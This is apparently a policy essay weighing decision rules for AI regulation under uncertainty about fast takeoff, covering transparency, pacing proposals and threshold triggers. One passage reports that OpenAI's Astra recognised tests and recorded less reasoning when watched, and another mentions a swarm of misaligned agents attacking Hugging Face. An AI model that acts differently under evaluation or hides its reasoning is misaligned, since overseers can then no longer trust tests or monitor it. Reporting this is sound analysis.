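The best-known objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Suppose someone proposes a worldwide halt to advanced AI, with a loss of 90 if AI is normal and 30 if takeoff is fast. The smallest loss in a takeoff is now 30, so every other policy's regret in a takeoff rises by 20. The largest regrets become 70 for resilience only, 30 for triggers, 20 for nonproliferation and 90 for the halt. The planner rejects the halt but switches from triggers to nonproliferation. A supporter of nonproliferation could therefore get it chosen by proposing a more extreme policy that has no chance of adoption.

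The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds the effect very widespread. It also explains, using axioms by the economist Jörg Stoye, that an added option cannot change the choice if some existing option is at least as good in every future. Adding the halt can still change the choice because the halt has the lowest loss in a takeoff.

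Manski replies that this dependence on the list of options does no harm in itself, since a planner who minimises regret need never choose a policy that does worse than another in every scenario. The economist Klaus Nehring goes further and argues that a robust choice should depend on the options available. A planner should list only options that the government could carry out. If no government can enforce a worldwide halt, a planner has no reason to regret not trying one. Limiting the list this way removes the easiest way to manipulate the choice, though officials would still have to agree on what is feasible.

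Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio applied minimax regret to climate policy in 2021. Dozens of research groups run climate models, and nobody can say which is best. Manski and his colleagues treated each credible model as possibly correct, rather than averaging the forecasts, and weighed the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from climate change under all of them. The same approach to AI would treat Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion and the AI Futures Project's takeoff model as two candidates. The AI Futures Project already has a numerical model, but someone would first have to estimate the losses under each policy if Narayanan and Kapoor's account were correct.

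### Sets of probabilities

A planner who can't settle on a single probability can use a set of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability for the second urn can explain both preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people consider several probabilities possible and judge each bet by the one least favourable to it.

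Their rule is therefore to compute each policy's expected loss under every probability in the set, and choose the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest. This is the same as minimizing ordinary expected loss when the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin when it contains every probability from 0 to 100 percent. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences obey their axioms behaves this way. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a person who finds two gambles equally good to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, someone who splits a stake between red and black in the second urn is sure to win half the prize.

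Sets of probabilities are natural for AI. Tokson suggests estimating the chance of extinction by multiplying three probabilities: that people build AI more capable than themselves, that it has the wrong goals, and that humanity then dies out. If each is between 10 and 50 percent, the product is between 0.1 and 12.5 percent. Breaking the question down may make it easier to discuss, but the top of the range is now 125 times the bottom, compared with five times for each separate probability.

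In the original table every policy loses more as p rises, so the worst case is always the highest probability in the set. Suppose a government considers every value from 1 to 20 percent. The upper end is the median expert's estimate, in METR's pilot survey, of the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The largest expected losses are 20 for resilience only, 13.6 for triggers and 26 for nonproliferation, so the government chooses triggers. If it considered nothing above 4 percent, it would choose resilience only.

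The choice therefore depends on the highest estimate the government is willing to include. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of estimates from a person's own preferences, which is little help to a committee deciding whose forecasts to include. Here the exact upper limit matters little, since the rule selects triggers for any limit between 5 and 64 percent. The rule also avoids the regret rule's flaw, because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, adding or removing an option never changes how it ranks the others.

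| Rule | Original table | Abuse of power entered | Worldwide halt added to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, p = 10% | Triggers | Triggers | Triggers |
| Maximin | Nonproliferation | Triggers | Nonproliferation |
| Minimax regret | Triggers | Triggers | Nonproliferation |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, p from 1% to 20% | Triggers | Triggers | Triggers |

New evidence can widen a range of probabilities, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that a person updates each probability in the set separately. Suppose someone has no idea whether a takeoff is coming, and a friend flips a fair coin out of sight. An informant then says that the coin landed heads if and only if a takeoff is coming. The person's probability for heads was exactly 50 percent and now ranges from 0 to 100 percent. Evidence about AI is rarely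 this contrived, but a government using this rule might find that a test result widens its range and pushes it towards caution without making a takeoff any likelier.

A related problem with minimax regret is that a plan that minimises regret today may no longer do so after new data arrive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of the rule that avoids this problem. This matters for AI because a government would revisit its choice with each generation of models.

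### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems such as climate change and water supply. Analysts using this method start with policies and search for the conditions in which each would fail, rather than following the usual approach of agreeing on probabilities and then looking for the best policy.

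1. They list the policies, the uncertain factors and the measures of success, and build a model that connects them.
2. They run every policy through hundreds or thousands of combinations of the uncertain factors, without saying how likely any of them is.
3. They search the results for the few factors that best explain where a promising policy does badly.
4. They show officials these weak points and the alternatives, and ask how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another policy became preferable.
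5. They revise the policy to cover its weak points and run the analysis again.

The table's loss of 60 for triggers assumes that the rules come into force when they should. Suppose they do so only a fraction f of the time, and that otherwise a takeoff causes the full loss of 100. The average loss in a takeoff is then 100 − 40f. If the triggers work half the time, they are the best policy only for p between about 9 and 37.5 percent, instead of between 4.8 and 64 percent. Under minimax regret, the planner switches to nonproliferation when f falls below 75 percent. Triggers remain the best policy for some values of p unless they work less than one time in eight.

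This example is useful even to an official who doesn't know p. The main weakness of triggers is that they may fail to fire. The government can do little about the probability of a takeoff, but it can make triggers more reliable, so the next version of the policy should have better tests and clearer thresholds. The example also suggests that triggers are worth preparing even if they are far from reliable.

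The method has limits too. It needs a model that can turn each combination of factors into a loss, and researchers on the two sides do not share one for AI. Analysts still choose which futures to run, so the list can still be incomplete. Success in 900 of 1,000 futures does not mean a 90 percent chance of success, because the futures are not a random sample. The method shows officials which conditions make a policy do badly, but they still have to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter.

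### Robust and acceptable policies

In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose two principles in place of expected utility. One is robustness, which means preferring policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them fail. The other is value pluralism, which means preferring policies that people with a wide range of values can accept. It also means opposing restrictions that people could reasonably reject. They recommend value pluralism partly because no single measure of loss suits everyone.

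Their definition of robustness is stricter than RAND's, which tolerates some harm in one future for the sake of large benefits in another. Taken literally, theirs forbids any policy that would do harm if the assumption behind it proved wrong. Compared with resilience only, triggers add 2 to the loss if AI is normal and reduce it by 40 in a takeoff. The rule forbids adopting them because they would be slightly harmful if the assumption of a takeoff proved wrong. But if a government already has triggers, the rule also forbids abolishing them, because that would add 40 to the loss if the assumption of a normal world proved wrong. The rule therefore favours whichever policy is already in place and ignores the size of the possible mistakes. Manski makes the same complaint about the statistical tests used to choose medical treatments.

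A looser reading is that the harm should be small compared with the possible benefit. This is sensible, but it again depends on the sizes and probabilities of both. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to use this reading, since they recommend openness measures that could do harm in a takeoff.

Value pluralism rules out policies that some people could reasonably reject, but it doesn't rank the ones that remain. The government still has to choose, whether several policies survive or none does. It could easily turn out that none survives here, since people who fear a takeoff could reject a resilience-only policy and people who fear the state could reject nonproliferation. Tokson objects that a ban on restrictions based on controversial beliefs would, if taken seriously, invalidate a great many existing laws.

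The principle is more useful for comparing how a policy looks under different values. Suppose one citizen counts any restriction in force as an extra loss of 30, and another counts the losses in a takeoff ten times over. Triggers restrict people only if they fire, so the first citizen puts the loss from triggers at 2 if AI is normal and 90 if takeoff is fast. The first citizen prefers triggers to resilience alone when p is above about 17 percent, and the second when p is above about 0.5 percent. If both put p at 20 percent, both would accept triggers over resilience alone, for different reasons, but they would still disagree about nonproliferation, which the second ranks first and the first ranks last. At 5 percent, the first would reject triggers too, and the government would have to decide how to weigh that objection against the second citizen's fear of a fast takeoff.

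## Measures that help in both cases and measures that divide the two sides

Decision rules are useful to a government only if it can estimate what a real measure would do in each possible future. The argument from unequal costs gives governments a reason to hedge, but it does not identify which measures to use, and a cheap, popular measure may do nothing in a fast takeoff.

### What the joint statement covers

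The best list of measures that both sides accept is the statement that Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published in Asterisk in November 2025. They support research on alignment and control, and they want governments to require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures. Independent auditors would evaluate each system during training as well as at the end. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and outside researchers would get legal protection for safety testing ("safe harbors"). Governments would hire experts who can evaluate models and coordinate defences that AI companies cannot build themselves. To prevent a secret intelligence explosion, companies would quickly publish capability trends, safety incidents, evaluation results and their methods for aligning and controlling models.

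The two sides agree less as AI becomes more capable. All five authors reject AI control of critical systems today, but the *AI 2027* side thinks it might make sense later, once someone has rigorously shown that the AI systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* side also expects controls that do not depend on alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it sees such controls as a stopgap.

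The two sides agree that companies should publish evaluation results, but they would interpret the same warning differently. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen treat some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can match the best human scores on a benchmark and still be far from doing the job. The two sides are working together on metrics that could show early which of the two futures is happening.

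The statement contains nothing about slowing AI development, licensing developers, blocking a dangerous model or restricting open weights.

### What transparency, audits and testing cost

The direct cost of these measures is small for frontier AI companies. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that meeting the rules would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value, a noticeable cost for a small firm. Auditing a frontier model costs far more, but frontier companies are also far richer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. If a company hosted 20 evaluators at $500,000 each per year, the annual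 bill would be $10 million, about one eight-thousandth of that amount. Britain started the taskforce that became AISI with £100 million.

A company can lose much more from a delay than it spends on salaries. According to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. A testing rule that applied to every leading company would spare the cautious ones some of this loss, though their customers would still have to wait.

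### What they would achieve in a takeoff

None of these measures slows a takeoff by itself, but they mainly help outsiders notice one sooner. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* in The Straits Times. Earlier estimates of this speedup ranged from 1.04 to 4 times and mostly came from surveys and experiments on programming alone. METR's access therefore produced more direct evidence on a question that divides the two sides, although only for one company.

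Officials may learn less from government testing than they hope. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra detected about half the time that testers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour in use. Tests of what a model can do are more reliable, because a model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can. Rodriguez adds that the testers told OpenAI they could not judge whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

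Information protects people only if someone can act on it. In the earlier example, triggers that always work reduce the loss in a takeoff from 100 to 60. If they work half the time, the average loss is 80. Suppose audits make the triggers work three-quarters of the time, which reduces the average loss to 70. Audits that cost 0.1 are then worth having as a hedge if the probability of a takeoff is above 1 percent. If no company or government would act on the results, the audits do not reduce the loss, and only their benefits in a normal world can justify them.

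Whistleblower protection costs almost nothing, and it can work even when a company misleads its auditors. But it depends on an employee recognising the danger and someone outside responding in time.

| Measure | If AI is normal | If takeoff is fast | Position of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reports | Help regulators and researchers | Give warning, slow nothing | Agree |
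| Whistleblower protection | Exposes misconduct | May expose hidden development | Agree |
| Outside audits | Check safety claims | Shorten the time to notice | Agree |
| Government testing | Finds risks of misuse | Weaker if models recognise tests | Agree |
| No AI control of critical systems | Prevents accidents | Contains AI for a time | Agree for current AI |
| Waiting period before new models do AI research | Costs little | Delays milestones by weeks or months | Not in the joint statement |
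| Government power to block a model | Officials may abuse it | May stop a dangerous system | Disagree |
| Pause and a treaty with China | Delays benefits, needs inspections | May buy years if it holds | Disagree, as do supporters of slowing |

### From a letter to a speed limit

Supporters of deliberately slowing AI development call it "pacing". On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures, and the number later reached 1,171. The signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a slowdown, because competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Developing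 the tools would restrict nobody, so Narayanan and Kapoor would have much less reason to object to it than to a slowdown.

In June, Amodei asked for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and of automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies must now improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he does not calculate the probability.

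He also explains why he had not supported a pause in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about alignment from them. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can now learn from current models how AI can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company with the access of an employee, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

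*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, sets out principles for a law. Diario TI summarises them in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Frontier companies, but not smaller ones, would have to assess risks before training a new model or using it internally, submit to outside tests, and admit embedded evaluators. For 60 to 90 days, they could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones, except in safety work. Regulators could block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei does not propose specific thresholds.

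Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said it had used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News.

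### How much time slowing would buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports median delays estimated with the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so the figures hold only if the project's account of AI progress is roughly right. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic kept up a 14-day waiting period throughout a takeoff, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

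If Amodei's "critical" capability arrives at about the same time as the automation of white-collar work, the 60-to-90-day rule would provide between a seventh and two-fifths of the year or two he wants, and the 14-day rule would provide less than a tenth.

These delays imply break-even probabilities if we assume that an extra year would remove 40 percent of a loss of 100, and that shorter delays would remove proportionately less. The 60-to-90-day rule would then remove 12 to 17, so if the rule itself caused a loss of 1, it would break even at a probability of 6 to 9 percent. The postponed training run would remove only 0.2 to 0.3. Even if postponing it caused a loss of just 0.1, the delay alone would justify it only at a probability of at least 30 percent. The security fixes are a better reason for postponing the run.

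A waiting period has an unusual advantage as a hedge, because it costs more speed when AI contributes more to its own development. Suppose a new model would make research g times as fast as the old one. If a company has to wait w days before using it, the delay is

w × (1 − 1/g).

A 75-day wait for a model that makes research 5 percent faster delays the company by about 3.6 days. For a model that doubles the speed of research, the delay is 37.5 days, and the delays add up over successive models. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about outside bottlenecks, models speed up research only slightly in a normal world, and the rule causes little delay.

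Their view of diffusion also weakens an economic objection to slowing. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) reports that 88 percent of surveyed organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but generative AI accounted for only 5.7 percent of working hours that August. If firms need years to reorganise around the models they already have, they lose little by receiving the next one a few months late. Some benefits, such as new medicines, may depend more directly on better models, so a slowdown could still delay them.

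Narayanan and Kapoor could still object to the rule. It slows development, and they would rather intervene at deployment. It also acts on anticipated harm, which is one of their marks of an extraordinary intervention. Amodei would let an agency extend the 60 to 90 days substantially, which is the kind of growth they warn about. A law could set a maximum that only the legislature could raise.

### Objections to slowing

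Some critics think the companies are asking for a slowdown because it would be good for business. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the proposal may be sincere but argues that frontier companies would benefit strategically from the extra time. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, told PYMNTS (*Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*) that most business customers do not use the newest models, so the companies can earn more by selling what they already have than by spending billions on training. New regulation could also hit the open-weight and Chinese models that undercut them on price.

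A company's motives do not determine whether a hedge works, but they are a reason to read a proposed law closely. If Mikhailov is right, a slowdown would cost the companies less than one might expect, which makes the hedge cheaper. The harm to competition would depend on whether the law covered rivals that pose no comparable danger.

Outsiders also can't easily check that a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough and where to draw the line between forbidden capabilities research and permitted safety research. Anthropic had told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That makes the delay believable, but it doesn't show that the company is keeping to the 14-day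 rule. Embedded evaluators could check this, and Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

Voluntary slowing is also fragile, because any company that slows down may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Rodriguez points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to allow itself looser requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A law would solve this problem among American companies.

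A waiting period for American companies would not bind Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They learn from the outputs of American models, copy efficiency gains that others have proven, and use stolen or leaked ideas. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all, and that withholding finished models from release would probably preserve it. If Chinese developers did not slow at all, the 3.5 to 5 months that Lifland expects from a waiting period would use up half or more of a lead of six to seven months.

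Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks the world needs to slow AI development for many years, far longer than the American lead allows. It wants an immediate pause in AI research and development to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They also disagree about method. The AI Futures Project would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds.

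Others who fear a takeoff find Anthropic's measures far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. He assumes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

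### Whether a middle position is coherent

A person who is unsure whether external bottlenecks will always limit AI or AI will soon overcome them can reasonably choose a policy by asking how it would do in each case. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a mixture of their worldview and that of *AI 2027* may be an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They are right that nobody can consistently believe both that the bottlenecks will always limit AI and that AI will soon overcome them, but a person who is unsure which is true is not combining the two beliefs.

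Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. Someone could agree that hospitals and factories will take decades to absorb AI and still doubt that it is easy to control a very capable system without aligning it. That person would expect a normal economy and support strict rules inside AI laboratories.

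Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, tries to plan for both futures. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, published in Hyperdimensional, he separates today's language models, which he thinks existing law can mostly handle with some adaptation, from possible future systems that can pursue goals over long periods and keep learning from experience. He guesses that the first such future systems will appear between 2029 and 2035. For now he supports measures that would be useful either way, and he needs much more confidence in a prediction before supporting a policy with real drawbacks.

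Ball has applied this standard to himself. He opposed SB 1047, the safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, partly because models did not yet reason well enough to worry him, and he publicly promised to change his mind if they did. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, persuaded him, and a year later he supported SB 53, the state's successor bill. He is cautious because early rules tend to last. By his account, the computing thresholds in SB 1047 were out of date before the governor vetoed it.

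Ball's position is coherent, but it depends on having enough time between the warning and the harm. He took a few weeks to decide that o1 met his condition, and California took about a year to get from there to a law. He also thinks governments should generally not base policy on the imagined effects of breakthroughs that have not happened. A waiting period for self-improving AI would fail that test until self-improvement was well under way, which may be too late. A reader of Ball's essay added that if the politics of AI become as coarse as he predicts, good laws may get harder to pass while he waits for certainty.

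Alexander's estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor are "maybe 75% allies" seems fair as a description of how much the two sides' policy lists overlap. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he counts transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation among the shared recommendations. But the remaining quarter contains most of the measures that could stop or slow a dangerous system. If the shared measures only provide information, the two sides could agree on three-quarters of the list and still disagree about most of the protection it would give in a takeoff.

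Narayanan and Kapoor give a practical reason to start with the shared measures. They expect even the relatively easy ones to be a huge challenge, and see little hope for radical measures if governments cannot manage the easier ones. Slowing AI development also depends on the shared measures, because without outside evaluators nobody could tell whether a company was keeping its newest model away from AI research.

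## Rules that tighten when a threshold is crossed

The measures that both sides accept mainly provide information, and a trigger set in advance makes it more likely that someone acts on that information. Most of the decision rules compared earlier favoured such triggers, but a trigger's value depends on how reliably it fires. By December 2026, several thresholds had been in place long enough to show how companies and governments treat them.

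### Adaptive regulation

Legislators who expect to get a rule partly wrong can arrange in advance to correct it, an approach known as adaptive regulation. The simplest form is a scheduled review. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a state department to consider each year, starting in 2027, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating.

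An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule lapses unless they vote to renew it. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, it set several new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It then repeatedly renewed the most disputed ones, which did not lapse until March 2020. An expiry date therefore only partly answers Kapoor and Narayanan's fear that controls keep tightening.

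Regulators can also revise rules as evidence arrives. For example, the NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA in response to new evidence, and the parties to the ozone treaty tightened their rules.

All of these arrangements leave the decision to whoever is in office when the evidence arrives. A trigger settles the decision in advance, which saves time and makes an unwelcome decision harder to put off. But the people who write a trigger know less about the danger than those who would otherwise decide later.

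### Adaptation pathways on the Rhine and the Thames

Water engineers have worked on this problem for longer than AI regulators, because flood defences take decades to build and nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel et al., 2013) describes a method tried out on the Rhine delta. Planners list the possible actions and estimate each one's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets the plan's objectives. They then draw the actions as lines on a diagram like a metro map, where each line ends at its tipping point and planners must change to another.

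In one illustrative map, current policy begins to miss its targets after four years. Of the four alternatives, two then work for a century in every climate scenario, one lasts about five more years, and one fails in only one scenario. A planner can choose that last option and know at what point to switch if that scenario occurs. The date of a tipping point, when a policy starts to miss its targets, only has to be roughly right, such as 40 to 60 years from now. Planners track a few indicators, called signposts, and take the next action when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger.

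Planners also have to allow for the time an action takes. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) count back from the tipping point by the time needed to study, prepare and build, which gives the last moment at which planners can decide. The signal has to come before then.

Designers of these rules want signposts that are measurable, give a signal early enough, rarely raise false alarms or miss real ones, convince decision-makers, and connect to an institution able to act. These aims conflict. For example, global sea level gives an early and fairly clean signal, but flood damage is more convincing because it is the harm people care about.

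Even a good signal does not always lead to action. The Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for climate change, appointed ten experts to watch for signals. They warned early that the sea might rise faster than the plan assumed. The programme responded with more research and did not speed up construction.

This method has changed the schedule of Britain's plan for the Thames estuary. The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the first full review moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's long-term replacement or upgrade from 2050 to 2040. The 2040 deadline allows 30 years for planning and construction before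 the chosen option must be working in 2070. The agency also now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream upgrades, instead of 5, because it had underestimated the time needed.

A ten-year review cycle works for the sea but is too slow for AI. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years. Reviews every three months would limit the growth between reviews to about 1.7-fold.

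### If-then commitments

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), by Holden Karnofsky, explains an idea similar to one he helped develop for AI companies in 2023. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain capability must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or further development if they are not ready.

His main example concerns chemical, biological and similar weapons. The capability that would trigger the rules, which he calls a tripwire, is advising someone with a college education but no special expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. This person might have $50,000 and six months. A company whose model could do this could release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice,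 and would have to protect its weights from terrorists. If it could not do both, it should not release or even store the model.

Nobody can test this tripwire directly, since the ideal experiment would have people make real weapons. Researchers can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with harmless substances, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests are easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show that a model is close. Karnofsky recommends a buffer, with the safeguards becoming compulsory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

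He thinks people who disagree about AI could accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon would expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it is distant would expect to pay for little more than the tests. In a follow-up, Karnofsky (2024) sketches tripwires for other dangers. The newsletter Transformer compares the approach to a group of researchers' proposal for a blueprint that sets out in advance how policy would respond to possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm.

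Karnofsky also wrote that voluntary commitments would probably not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that regulation and probably international coordination would have to follow. He warned that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be mature enough to contain them.

### The six parts of a trigger

A trigger needs answers to six questions. The EU's AI Act answers all of them for general-purpose models, so it makes a convenient example.

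- **What is measured?** The computing power used to train the model.
- **Who measures it?** The developer, which must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.
- **What is the threshold?** 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.
- **What follows?** The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.
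- **Who can waive it?** The Commission, if the developer shows that its model exceptionally poses no such risk.
- **How is it lifted?** The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission has designated its model.

The EU only presumes that a model above its threshold is risky. That is sensible for an imperfect measure, because it moves the burden of proof to the company that knows the model best. The measure is only indirectly related to harm, but a company can calculate it before training begins.

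Voluntary commitments tend to leave the last two questions to the company. When OpenAI paused work in September 2026, it chose to pause, set the scope and would judge when the pause could end.

### Where the threshold has to be

The Dutch method of reasoning backwards gives a simple formula for AI. Let D be the length of task at which a model becomes dangerous, R the time that a full response takes, and d the time in which task length doubles. The trigger has to be no higher than

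T = D / 2^(R/d).

Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins when models can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a month of a person's work. If task length doubles every four months and the response takes 12 months, it will double three times during the response. The trigger must therefore be 160 / 8, or 20 hours.

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 4 months | Every 3 months | Every 2 months |
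|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 95 hours | 80 hours | 57 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 24 months | 2.5 hours | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |

R includes the delays in noticing, deciding, building a defence and spreading it. If a government began to draft a law only when the trigger fired, R would be years. The 44 months between the release of ChatGPT and the date when the Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models are enough time for 11 doublings, at one every four months. With a delay that long, the trigger would have had to be below five minutes, and GPT-4 reached 3.5 minutes in March 2023.

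The trigger fires one doubling time too late if danger begins at 80 hours instead of 160, or if a test measures a model's task length as half its true value. Someone who thinks either mistake is likely should halve the threshold.

For most of 2026, nobody could have reliably measured whether a model had crossed a 20-hour trigger, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using. On 20 November, METR published new results from longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, these models had passed the 20-hour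 trigger before METR had a test that could show it. If that trend continues, models will reach 160 hours about seven months after GPT-6 Astra's release, so a 12-month response that began at the release would finish about five months too late.

The table also shows that different parts of a response need different triggers. If the law, the inspectors and the tests already exist, and an order to stop training takes three months to carry out, the order can wait until models reach 95 hours. Passing the law and hiring the inspectors might take 24 months, which requires a trigger at 2.5 hours. GPT-5 passed that point in August 2025, so in this example governments should already be doing that work.

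### What companies did at their own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 grouped models into safety levels. The company promised to pause training or release if it could not put a level's safeguards in place in time. Under this policy, it launched Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, although it had not established that it could. This precaution was close to the buffer Karnofsky had recommended.

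Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). Anthropic's later six-week postponement of a training run, and its 14-day waiting period, were new decisions that the old pledge did not require.

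Under its first Preparedness Framework, as Karnofsky described it, OpenAI could keep developing a model only if its danger was rated "high" or lower with safeguards in place. The framework, rewritten in 2025, now requires that models at the top level, "critical", have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development as well as at release.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed in "Path to Astra" that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began releasing Astra, but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold changed what OpenAI released and to whom, but did not prevent the release. Whether the original framework would have prevented it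 depends on how OpenAI would have scored Astra with its safeguards in place.

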